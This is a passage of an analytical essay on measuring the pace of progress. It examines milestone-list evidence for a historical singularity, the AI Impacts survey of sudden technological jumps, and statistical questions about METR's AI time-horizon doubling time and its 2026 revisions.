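| Agriculture, first cities | 10,096 | 46% |
| Wheel, writing | 5,476 | 53% |
| Democracy, Buddha | 2,562 | 44% |
| Zero, decimals | 1,441 | 64% |
| Printing, scientific method | 513 | 56% |
| Industrial Revolution | 226 | 46% |
| Modern physics, electricity | 123 | 37% |
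| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 77 | 60% |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 31 | 90% |
| AI, social media | 3 | |

The period starts with fire, which leaves 13 events to test. On average they happened 664,600 years after the start, while the middle of the period is at about 350,000 years. The denominator is 700,026 × √(1/156), or about 56,000, so

U = (664,600 − 350,000) / 56,000 = 5.6.

Even if all 13 events had happened this year, U would be only 6.2, so the test rejects a constant rate about as firmly as it can.

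However, the test assumes that the list is either complete or a fair sample, so that an important event from 300,000 years ago had the same chance of being included as one from 1990. That is reasonable for machine breakdowns, because someone logs each one when it happens. But Modis chose the milestones in the 21st century, and written records cover less than 1% of the period.

### Fading memory

Suppose instead that important events have always happened at a steady rate of λ per year, but that people gradually forget them. Let the chance that an event appears on today's list be *k*/*a*, where *a* is its age and *k* a constant. An event from 1,000 years ago is then ten times less likely to be listed than one from 100 years ago. The expected number of listed events with ages between *a* and *b* is the sum of these chances over all the years in between:

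∫ λ*k*/*x* d*x* (from *a* to *b*) = λ*k* ln(*b*/*a*).

This depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, so the list will contain about as many events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 10 to 100 years ago, although the first period is ten times as long. The events are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale of age. If λ*k* is 1.44, the list has on average one event for each halving of age, for example at 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago. The gaps between these events are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years, which is the halving pattern that Schmidhuber found, even though nothing in this imaginary world has sped up.

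Schmidhuber suggested in the same paper that people and societies may give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past, which would make remembered events always seem to accelerate. He imagined historians in 1525 looking back on European printing (around 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. They could have used the same reasoning to predict that history would converge around 1540. Schmidhuber also warned readers that he might be biased, because he was born in 1963 and hoped to witness the convergence, which gave him a reason to notice patterns that put it within his lifetime.

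If the chance of remembering an event is *k*/*a*, the gaps converge on the present, but most of these lists converge a few decades later. The formula can't hold for very recent events, though, because no chance can exceed 100% and historians need time to recognise what was important. If the chance is *k*/(*a* + 30) instead, the list converges 30 years after its author compiled it, and a list compiled later will converge later, as Modis's milestones do. When gaps keep halving, all future gaps add up to the length of the last one. In 2002, Modis's last gap ran from about 1950 to 1995, which put the convergence in 2040. With AI added in 2023, the last gap is 28 years and the date moves to 2051.

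Fading memory also accounts for the result of the Laplace test. If 13 events are scattered at random on a logarithmic scale between 3 and 700,000 years ago, U will be about 5.2, give or take 0.6. The real list gave 5.6. A fairer test uses the logarithm of each event's age in place of its date, so that the null model is fading memory at a constant rate of events. With fire and AI marking the ends of the period, the 12 milestones in between give

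U = (2.52 − 2.68) / 0.45 = −0.4.

So the milestones are no more crowded towards the present than forgetting alone would make them. If the true rate rises evenly along the logarithmic scale, this test with 12 events has about an 80% chance of detecting a twentyfold rise, but only about a 57% chance of detecting a tenfold rise.

History may still have accelerated. The rate at which events appear on a list is the true rate multiplied by the chance of being remembered, and the list alone can't separate the two. A constant rate with memory that fades as 1/*a* produces the same list as perfect memory with a rate that rises as 1/*a*, and the truth could be a mixture of both. Some real acceleration is likely, since a world with billions of people should produce more inventions than one with a few million. Measuring it requires other evidence, such as estimates of population or economic output.

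### Fifteen lists with one bias

Several of Kurzweil's 15 lists are connected, so together they give weaker support than 15 separate results would. Two are by Modis, who acknowledged that the other 12 sources had influenced the 2002 list. Two more, by a symposium and by the anthropologist Phillip Tobias, come from the same book. Modis also supplied the exact dates for the lists by Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer.

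The lists overlap least in recent history, the period that matters most here. Many of them are about the history of life and end with early humans. Of the 13 that Modis used in 2002, only five name an event from the past thousand years. Modis included a personal list partly because, among the others, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century. The trend in recent technology therefore depends mostly on one person's judgement. Kurzweil's source notes for *Countdown to Singularity* cite research papers for many of the events. Good sources make the dates more accurate, but they don't make the choice of events less personal.

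Korotayev has a better argument for independence, which is that Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work and shared no sources. Modis used Western works in English, while Panov relied mainly on Russian ones. Their lists differ a lot, especially between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, yet the fitted curves are almost the same. Copying is therefore unlikely, but a shared bias is still possible, because both men looked back from around the year 2000 and their sources relied on the same incomplete record of the distant past. Schmidhuber made a similar objection to Kurzweil's historians, who were all contemporaries.

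An accident in Sagan's list shows how much the method of choosing events matters. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second stands for about 475 years. He gave roughly one entry per second for the last few seconds, so the last 11 entries, which cover the past 4,800 years, are all 400 to 500 years apart and show no acceleration. Modis treated this as a defect of the calendar format, and it is one, because the format forces the entries to be evenly spaced. A list that gives equal space to each tenfold step in age has a similar defect, because it forces the entries to accelerate.

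Modis built that second kind of spacing into the canonical milestones. He combined the 302 dates by sorting them into intervals that grew logarithmically longer towards the past, chosen so that each would contain one cluster. Each cluster became a milestone. This made the gaps between milestones more regular than in the original lists, much as dropping the small extinction peaks made the remaining ones look more periodic.

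### Why the fit is almost perfect

An R² of 0.999 sounds like overwhelming evidence, but these charts would produce a high value almost regardless of what happened. They compare the age of an event with the gap that followed it, and the age is a cumulative sum:

age of an event = gap after it + all later gaps + time since the last event.

The gap between a milestone and the next one is always part of the milestone's age, so only old events can have long gaps after them. An event from 1,000 years ago, for example, cannot have a gap of a million years after it. When ages range from decades to billions of years, this is enough to put the points near a line. If 27 dates are scattered at random on a logarithmic scale between 5 years and 10 billion years ago, R² averages about 0.97. If the person choosing the dates also avoids near-duplicates and long blanks, so that every gap is between a third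 and 70% of the age, R² rises to about 0.999.

This also explains why Korotayev's two curves are so similar. Any list that is evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale gives a hyperbola. The constant *C* depends on how many events the list has. Over such a span, 20 events give about 1.6 and 27 give about 1.9. The convergence date depends on when the author compiled the list, and Modis and Panov compiled theirs within a few years of each other.

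A high R² is also weak evidence for the date. Modis's milestones give an R² of 0.9989 with the convergence in 2029, 0.9986 with it in 2000, and about 0.998 with it in 2100. Shifting the convergence by a few decades makes no difference for an event 100 million years ago, so only the last half-dozen milestones contain any information about the date.

Kevin Kelly made the related point in the blog *The Technium* that the singularity always appears to be about now on a chart like Kurzweil's, which plots time before the present on a logarithmic scale. Kelly cited the blogger Kevin Drum, who had extended Kurzweil's line to the present. Kurzweil called this extension "utterly invalid" in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. In a reply printed in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), he explained that the chart was only meant to show that events had accelerated in the past, and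 that a forecast would need an ordinary time axis. That is a fair defence against Drum's extension, but the chart can't establish past acceleration either, because it would look the same if events had happened at a steady rate and more of the older ones had been forgotten.

The case for a slowdown has a similar weakness. In 2002, the logistic curve fitted Modis's data better than the exponential one. Its BIC was lower by 4.8, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 11. But the two curves differ mainly in the most recent milestones, and Modis had only one date for each of those, so he couldn't estimate the error from the spread of dates. He assigned them the average error of the other milestones, a choice he described as arbitrary.

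Including or omitting a single event may matter even more. Modis had no milestone between the transistor and the Internet. That gap of about 45 years was hardly shorter than the 50-year gap before it, so the acceleration seems to end there. Kurzweil counted the personal computer as a separate event, which splits the gap in two and makes the acceleration seem to continue.

The 2026 version fits a curve with three adjustable parameters to 13 data points, with an R² of 0.980. Eight of the points are below about 3% of the largest value, so the fit depends almost entirely on the other five. The curve peaks at milestone 13.7, after the last data point, so the decline Modis expects is an extrapolation and has not yet appeared in the data.

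### AI winters

Some people see a cycle of booms and "winters" in the history of AI. Governments cut funding in the mid-1970s, after researchers failed to deliver on early promises, and a second collapse began around 1987, when companies lost interest in specialised AI computers and expert systems. Disappointment plausibly follows hype, but not necessarily at regular intervals.

Two AI winters give only one interval, about 13 years. Any two dates fit some cycle perfectly, so they can't be used to test whether winters recur regularly. A 13-year cycle would have put further winters around 2000 and 2013, but by 2013 companies were competing to hire neural network specialists.

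Some histories add an earlier setback in 1966, when an American report criticised machine translation and funding for it largely stopped. That makes the intervals roughly 8 and 13 years, which is not very regular. Even more similar intervals would have been weak evidence of a pattern, because if the middle of three dates is placed at random between the other two, the longer interval is less than one and a half times the shorter one 20% of the time.

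## The AI Impacts search for sudden jumps in past technologies

Milestone lists give dates but no measurements, so they don't show how large each advance was. The research group AI Impacts instead collected measurements, such as the heights of buildings and the power of explosives, and searched them for sudden jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) grew out of a disagreement about whether AI will improve abruptly on its way to human-level ability. The group wanted to know the *base rate*, the frequency of jumps in technology generally, before considering evidence about AI in particular.

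### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure:

1. Collect technologies that might have jumped. The group gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs.
2. Find a measure with historical data. For the cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, this was the weight of cotton ginned per person per day.
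3. At each new point, decide what trend the earlier points followed and calculate its rate.
4. Work out how many years ahead of that trend the new point arrived.
5. Judge whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it. If so, the jump is *robust*.

Many suggestions fell away for lack of data, which left 38 trends in 21 areas. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a summary by the project's lead author, gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in others.)

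The formula for the fourth step is

years ahead = (rise since the last point / earlier rate per year) − years since the last point.

If a trend has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 30 in one year, the new point is 30/2 − 1 = 14 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of between ten and a hundred years *moderate* and a jump of a hundred years or more *large*. A technology that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count, because the formula subtracts the years that passed.

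Choosing the earlier trend is the difficult part. The researchers judged by eye whether progress had been linear or exponential, and leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. If progress sped up, they kept the old trend for the first surprising point and started a new one only after two surprising points in a row. They calculated the rate from the first and last points of the trend instead of fitting a line to all of them.

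These choices matter most when there are few points. Suppose the earlier trend consists of three measurements taken ten years apart, 60, 79 and 100, and a year later someone reaches 130. A straight line fitted to the earlier points rises 2 units a year, which puts the new point 14 years ahead, a moderate jump. An exponential curve growing 2.6% a year fits them about as well, but it puts the new point only 9.3 years ahead, too few to count as a jump. Even if the straight line is right, errors of up to 5 units in the first and last measurements mean the new point could be anywhere from 9 to 22 years ahead.

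Real cases can rest on even less. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an annual image-labelling competition, with an error rate of 16.4%. No earlier entry had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no ten-year jump, but the competition began in 2010, so there were only two earlier years of results. If the best error rate had fallen by less than about 0.8 percentage points between those two years, AlexNet would have counted as a ten-year jump.

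AI Impacts compares a departure from the trend with the trend's slope, whereas a statistical test compares it with the usual scatter around the trend. When a trend is almost flat, even tiny improvements therefore count as large jumps. In Grace's data, the tallest structures grew from 5 to 13 metres over 7,000 years, so a building just 12 centimetres taller than the record would have been about a century ahead of the trend. The only safeguard against this is the judgement about robustness, which came from one researcher's reading of each graph.

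The measure also cannot distinguish a level shift from a slope change when the new point arrives. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the next record comes two years later, that record contains 20 years of progress at the old rate and registers as an 18-year jump. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and that in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. Grace suggested that a jump might be a warning of faster progress to come. That may be true, but some of this overlap is automatic because the measure can register a faster pace as a jump.

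### Ten events, or 88 jumps

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
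| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Temperature of superconductors | 140 |

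Five more events produced moderate robust jumps: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, a record-breaking aeroplane in 1956, metal pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai.

The project's main page gives much higher numbers because it also includes jumps that were not robust and counts an event once for every trend in which it caused a jump.

| Kind of jump | Jumps in individual trends | Events that caused them |
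|---|---|---|
| All of ten years or more | 88 | 63 |
| Large | 39 | 29 |
| Robust | 20 | 15 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 10 |

The ten events account for 14 jumps because the pyramid set records in three overlapping height trends, and the *Great Eastern* and the transatlantic flight each set records in two. Grace thinks it is better to count events, since anyone can define more trends by varying a measure slightly.

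More than three-quarters of the 88 jumps were not robust. Some came from data so sparse that a jump was unremarkable. The figures for European book production, for example, are 50 or 100 years apart, so one of them can easily be a century ahead of the trend. Even the Eiffel Tower, which was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, is on the list of robust events only for a 54-year jump on another measure. Grace expected some errors in the list but would have been surprised if it gained or lost more than three entries.

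A jump in a frontier series can also come from gradual progress that the series does not show. Aeroplanes improved steadily after 1903, but none could fly the 1,600 miles across the Atlantic until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so the first flight across made the record for crossing speed jump. If the Wright brothers' first plane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

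Some of the large jumps had little practical value at first. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, and it failed within weeks. Korzekwa (2022) writes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that first versions are almost always of little use but improve very quickly. Korzekwa, who also worked on the survey, had not checked this pattern rigorously.

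### Nuclear weapons

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. In 1945 the plutonium bomb Fat Man was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats the earlier progress as exponential and puts the bomb about 7,000 years ahead of that trend. Without the earliest data point, for gunpowder, the figure is over 3,000 years.

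On a straight line through the same rough figures, explosives gained 1.5 units in a thousand years, and Fat Man would be three million years ahead of the trend. The choice of curve therefore changes the size of the jump by a factor of several hundred, but no plausible curve removes it. Progress didn't return to its old rate afterwards. The best explosive of 1960 was five million times as powerful as TNT (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

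The cost of explosive power, however, may not have jumped. AI Impacts estimated that producing one more early bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs. TNT had cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive and not the rest of the bomb, but it gives no sign of a sudden improvement.

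AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers one explanation for the difference. People work hard to improve the things they care about most, such as cost, and usually find many small improvements, which makes progress smooth. Fewer people had been trying to maximise power per weight. The survey's other trends fit this idea, though not conclusively. The 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that measured a product's overall performance had a large jump. But 39% of all the trends had one, and at that rate all six would lack one by chance about 5% of the time.

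### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The record was 4.2 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 and 35 K in 1986, a rise of 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBa₂Cu₃O₇ reached 93 K, so it was

58/0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

ahead. That is the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, which uses a straight line.

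On an exponential curve between the same two dates, the temperature would have risen by 2.9% a year and the 1987 record would be only about 34 years ahead. The jump would then count as moderate, and the list of large robust events would shrink to nine. The straight line has better support here, because it passes through 16.5 K in 1941, when the record was 16 K, while the exponential curve passes through 9.8 K.

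Whether 1987 brought a level shift or a slope change is harder to say. AI Impacts calculated that the rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year, and Grace called this a striking example of a new technology bringing a new rate of progress. But AI Impacts had extended its data to 2015 by including hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at high temperatures only under extreme pressure. At ordinary pressure, progress nearly stopped. A presentation published by the National Academies lists a record of 133 K in 1993. The next record it lists is 151 K, which Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026) reported in March in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*. They squeezed a known material, then released the pressure in a way that preserved its improved properties.

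A rise of 18 K in 33 years is 0.55 K a year, much closer to the rate before 1986 than to 5.7 K a year. The record at ordinary pressure therefore looks like a level shift of about 100 K spread over a few years. An analyst in 1993 would have calculated a new rate of 14 K a year since 1986 and would have had good reason to call it a slope change.

### Suggestions that already looked abrupt

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts warns that people suggested the cases because they looked discontinuous, so it calls the results a loose upper bound on the rate for technologies in general.

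A simple calculation shows how much this selection effect could matter. If only 5% of technologies ever made a large robust jump, but people were ten times as likely to suggest one that did, 34% of the suggestions would be technologies that jumped, close to the 32% that AI Impacts found. If people were only twice as likely to suggest such technologies, that 32% would imply a true rate of 19%. Nobody knows how strong the preference was, so the survey is compatible with both rates.

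The trends also overlap. Nine of the 21 areas they cover had a large robust jump, but three of those nine involve crossing the Atlantic. On the other hand, the rate could be too low, because AI Impacts did not search the whole history of every trend and may have missed jumps.

Finally, the upper bound depends on which curves the researchers allowed. The size of British warships between 1637 and 1876 had 17 moderate jumps on two measures if growth was linear or exponential. All 17 disappear if the trend is a hyperbola, the curve that Korotayev fitted to milestones, and the *Great Eastern* is then 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of about 400. But the hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

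### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere, who had also studied ship sizes, tried to avoid the selection effect. Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, assuming that its editors had not been thinking about sudden jumps. After reading up on each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere judged that 19 had made a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, including one of the uncertain cases, seemed to have made a "big" jump, a rate of 24%. With a sample of 50, the margin of error runs from about 14% to 37%.

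This removes much of the bias in choosing cases but requires more judgement in assessing them. Sempere suspected that an interest in jumps might lead to false positives. The 12 cases also have different measures, including the cost of aluminium and the speed of making cars. The transistor is among them because of a new design in 1959, although the cost of computation kept falling at about the same rate as before.

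To make the figure comparable with the AI Impacts survey, Sempere assumed that closer investigation would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust, which leaves 4 out of 50, or 8%. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the group had already examined seven of the technologies that Sempere rated as big and had confirmed three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would be confirmed, or 10% of the 50. But seven is a very small sample, and the result is compatible with anything from one to ten of the 12.

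Sempere thought the robustness test was too strict because it excluded the fall in book prices after the invention of printing. AI Impacts had left out this fall because prices had dropped about as sharply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. A strict test will miss some real jumps when the data are poor, so the 8% may be too low, although it may also be too high.

### From past technologies to AI

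Large jumps happen in perhaps a tenth of technologies at some point in their history. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a separate page about AI that matches humans in every area, calls the base rate low. In 2020 Grace wrote that jumps were more common than expected, though "still not that common". These descriptions are compatible, but a forecast requires a rate per year or per measurement, and those numbers differ.

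AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year, and found that 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. The two rates give similar forecasts for a slow-moving record like the height of buildings, but AI records are set much more often. Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models span about four years. The yearly rate gives a 0.4% chance of a large jump in that series, while the rate per data point gives 21%. We can't tell from the survey which rate applies to AI.

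Sempere also estimated about 0.1% a year, but relied partly on the one-third from AI Impacts, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the estimates were independent. For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point, and admitted having no principled method for doing so. One reason for the increase was that the language model GPT-3 might have been a jump. Readers disagreed, because GPT-3's performance had followed a trend that its developers had identified in advance. The base rate could not settle this disagreement, which was about whether one particular model had departed from its trend.

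The size of the jumps is an even bigger obstacle. The survey counts only jumps of ten years or more, while current disputes about AI, including the one over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, concern models that arrived months ahead of a trend. Neither of the survey's two AI trends, image recognition and computer chess, had a jump by that standard. Yet the best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead of the trend, which would be an extraordinary result for an AI model today.

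A base rate does show how much evidence a claim needs. If 1.4% of new points are jumps, then evidence that favours a jump by 17 to 1, which is as strong as the evidence for a slope change in the ten invented values, raises the probability of a jump to only 19%. The starting figure should probably be higher than 1.4% for a model that is six months or a year ahead, because small departures from a trend are more common than large ones. AI Impacts did not count small departures, so researchers have to estimate their frequency from the scatter in the AI series.

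## METR's time horizon: has the doubling time shortened?

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. The difference matters for forecasts because a horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

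### From timed tasks to a trend

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if there were no successful attempts. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

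The next step is to fit a curve for each model:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the model's horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, which makes β roughly 1. On tasks of four hours, the same curve gives it a 20% chance.

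Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The estimated doubling time was 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. The individual horizons are much less certain, and could often be off by a factor of two in either direction. But if the tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the slope barely changes.

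### How few models carried the faster trend

Some of the latest models lay above the trend line, and fitting only the models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 104 days. Kwa and colleagues had only six models for 2024 and early 2025, and they wrote that the difference from the overall trend was hard to distinguish from noise. Nobody had named 2024 in advance as the year of a change, so this break was found by searching the data.

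With so few models, the estimated doubling time can depend heavily on which model is the starting point. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes in May 2024, and o1 had 39 minutes that December. The horizon doubled every 180 days when measured from GPT-4 to o1, but every 99 days when measured from GPT-4o. This may be why ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024, far above METR's 104. He put it at about 135 days for 2025.

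By the end of 2025, METR had measured enough models for a rough version of the test that climate scientists use (Epoch AI has run fuller tests on METR's data). A straight line through METR's original estimates for 16 frontier models, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, gives a doubling time of 197 days. A line that may bend at the start of 2024 gives about 230 days before the bend and 140 after it. The F statistic for the bend is about 16, well above the threshold, which is 4.7 if the date was named in advance and roughly 10 if it was chosen by searching the data. A steadily steepening curve fits just as well as the bent line, so the data provide decent evidence of a speed-up but none for a particular date.

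That F is probably too high, because it assumes independent errors, while the models share tasks and often technology. The tasks that determine the horizon estimates also change along the series, which could affect the trend. Models from before 2023 failed every task that takes a person more than a minute, so their horizons depend almost entirely on 66 tasks that take 30 seconds or less. Later horizons depend on longer tasks, which METR timed differently. Reassuringly, without the short tasks, the doubling time for models from 2023 to early 2025 was 191 days, close to the long-run figure.

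### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

| Models included | Original doubling time | Revised doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

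(The revised figure in the first row still uses the old estimates for the three oldest models.)

Progress since 2023 looks faster in the revised estimates because they are lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimated horizons fell by 35% and 57% for the two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the original estimates imply a doubling every 172 days and the revised ones every 151 days, although neither model had changed.

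The table overlaps too much with the earlier study to count as independent confirmation of the speed-up, because 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old set and the 14 models came from the old list. If the old tasks happened to favour recent models, most of that bias will have carried over.

The overlap between the two sets of tasks also makes chance a less likely explanation for the change in doubling time. The revised estimate of 131 days lies within the original 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but that interval covers the variation expected if every task were replaced. About two-thirds of the tasks carried over, although METR had revised a third of those, so chance alone should have moved the result less. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and so measure a slightly different trend.

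*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, estimated that time horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts.

### Why the newest estimates are the least certain

A slope depends heavily on its end points, and the latest end point is the hardest to measure. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction shortened the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. METR then tried other reasonable analysis choices, and the table shows how each changes the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time.

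| Change to the analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use a different curve | down to about 8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in task lengths | about 8 hours, but anywhere from 5 to 12 |

Better results on easy tasks can shorten the horizon, as in the second row, though this seems backwards. When a model occasionally fails a trivial task, the fitted curve has to be shallow, and a shallow curve doesn't fall to 50% until the tasks are longer. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

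The estimate can depend heavily on a few tasks. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 to 7 hours, mostly because of five research tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 implies a doubling time of about 60 days with the public tasks and about 145 days without them.

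Most of these choices matter much less over several years. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) adjusted the human times to account for failed attempts and small samples. Counting failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that lengthens all horizons by the same percentage doesn't affect the doubling time.

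An error in METR's estimates of task length that grows with the length of the task would distort the measured doubling time. People have completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the rest take. METR acknowledges in a note that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, the latest horizons are twice as long as they should be. Correcting this over a two-year period would raise the doubling time from 109 days to about 128. An error of this size would explain only a small part of the difference from 212 days.

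### Four curves that agree about the past

The statistical argument about the shape of the trend is harder to settle. Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the revised data with a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tasks together with the models' abilities. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, but Moss let their difficulty vary. Moss then fitted four shapes of growth and calculated when models would complete half of all tasks of a given length.

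| Growth of ability over time | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic, speeding up | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

On this scale, a straight line means that the horizon doubles at a constant rate. Moss put the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, but found that all four shapes fitted about equally well. Their predictive scores differed by at most six points. Those scores are uncertain and mostly reflect how well the statistical model predicts results on individual tasks. There are only about 15 AI models from which to judge the shape of the trend. A six-point gap is therefore weaker evidence here than it would be between two forecasts fixed in advance, where it would mean odds of about 400 to one.

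The forecasts for 125-year tasks range from 2029 to never, depending on the shape of the curve. Each curve's forecast is also uncertain, and the ranges for the straight line and the quadratic overlap from mid-2031 to March 2032. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by Moss's starting assumptions.

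None of the four shapes includes a break, so Moss's result does not show whether the doubling time changed in 2024. The revised data also begin near the suspected change, which leaves little of the old trend for comparison. After a METR researcher pointed this out, Moss added the older models. The scores then differed by at most three points, but the data now had a kink that no smooth curve fit well. Moss did not fit a line with a bend because the calculations took too long.

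Moss also argues that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, but this criticism is more about how long the horizons are than how fast they grow. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. The two models differ partly in how they treat tasks whose length is only an estimate.

### A ceiling in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* uses two models to argue for a plateau. The simpler one is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. For 15 frontier AI models up to November 2025, the best-fitting sigmoid had its midpoint on 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

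How the exponential and sigmoid curves compare depends on the scale used to measure their errors. The paper measures errors in minutes, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so errors count as percentages. When errors are measured in minutes, the result depends almost entirely on the latest models, because their horizons are so long. A single error of 71 minutes would account for the exponential curve's entire squared error. The sigmoid's typical error is about five minutes, which is tiny for a model with a horizon of 173 minutes but as large as GPT-4's whole horizon.

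A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best models of June 2025 had horizons of a little over 100 minutes, so a sigmoid with its midpoint there has a ceiling of about three and a half hours. To rise that steeply towards its midpoint, the curve has to double about every three months in its early years. It therefore gives the first GPT-4 a horizon of less than half a minute. METR measured 5.4 minutes, so the curve is a terrible fit on a logarithmic scale.

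New models have since exceeded the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, though its lower bound was only 110 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is entirely above three and a half hours.

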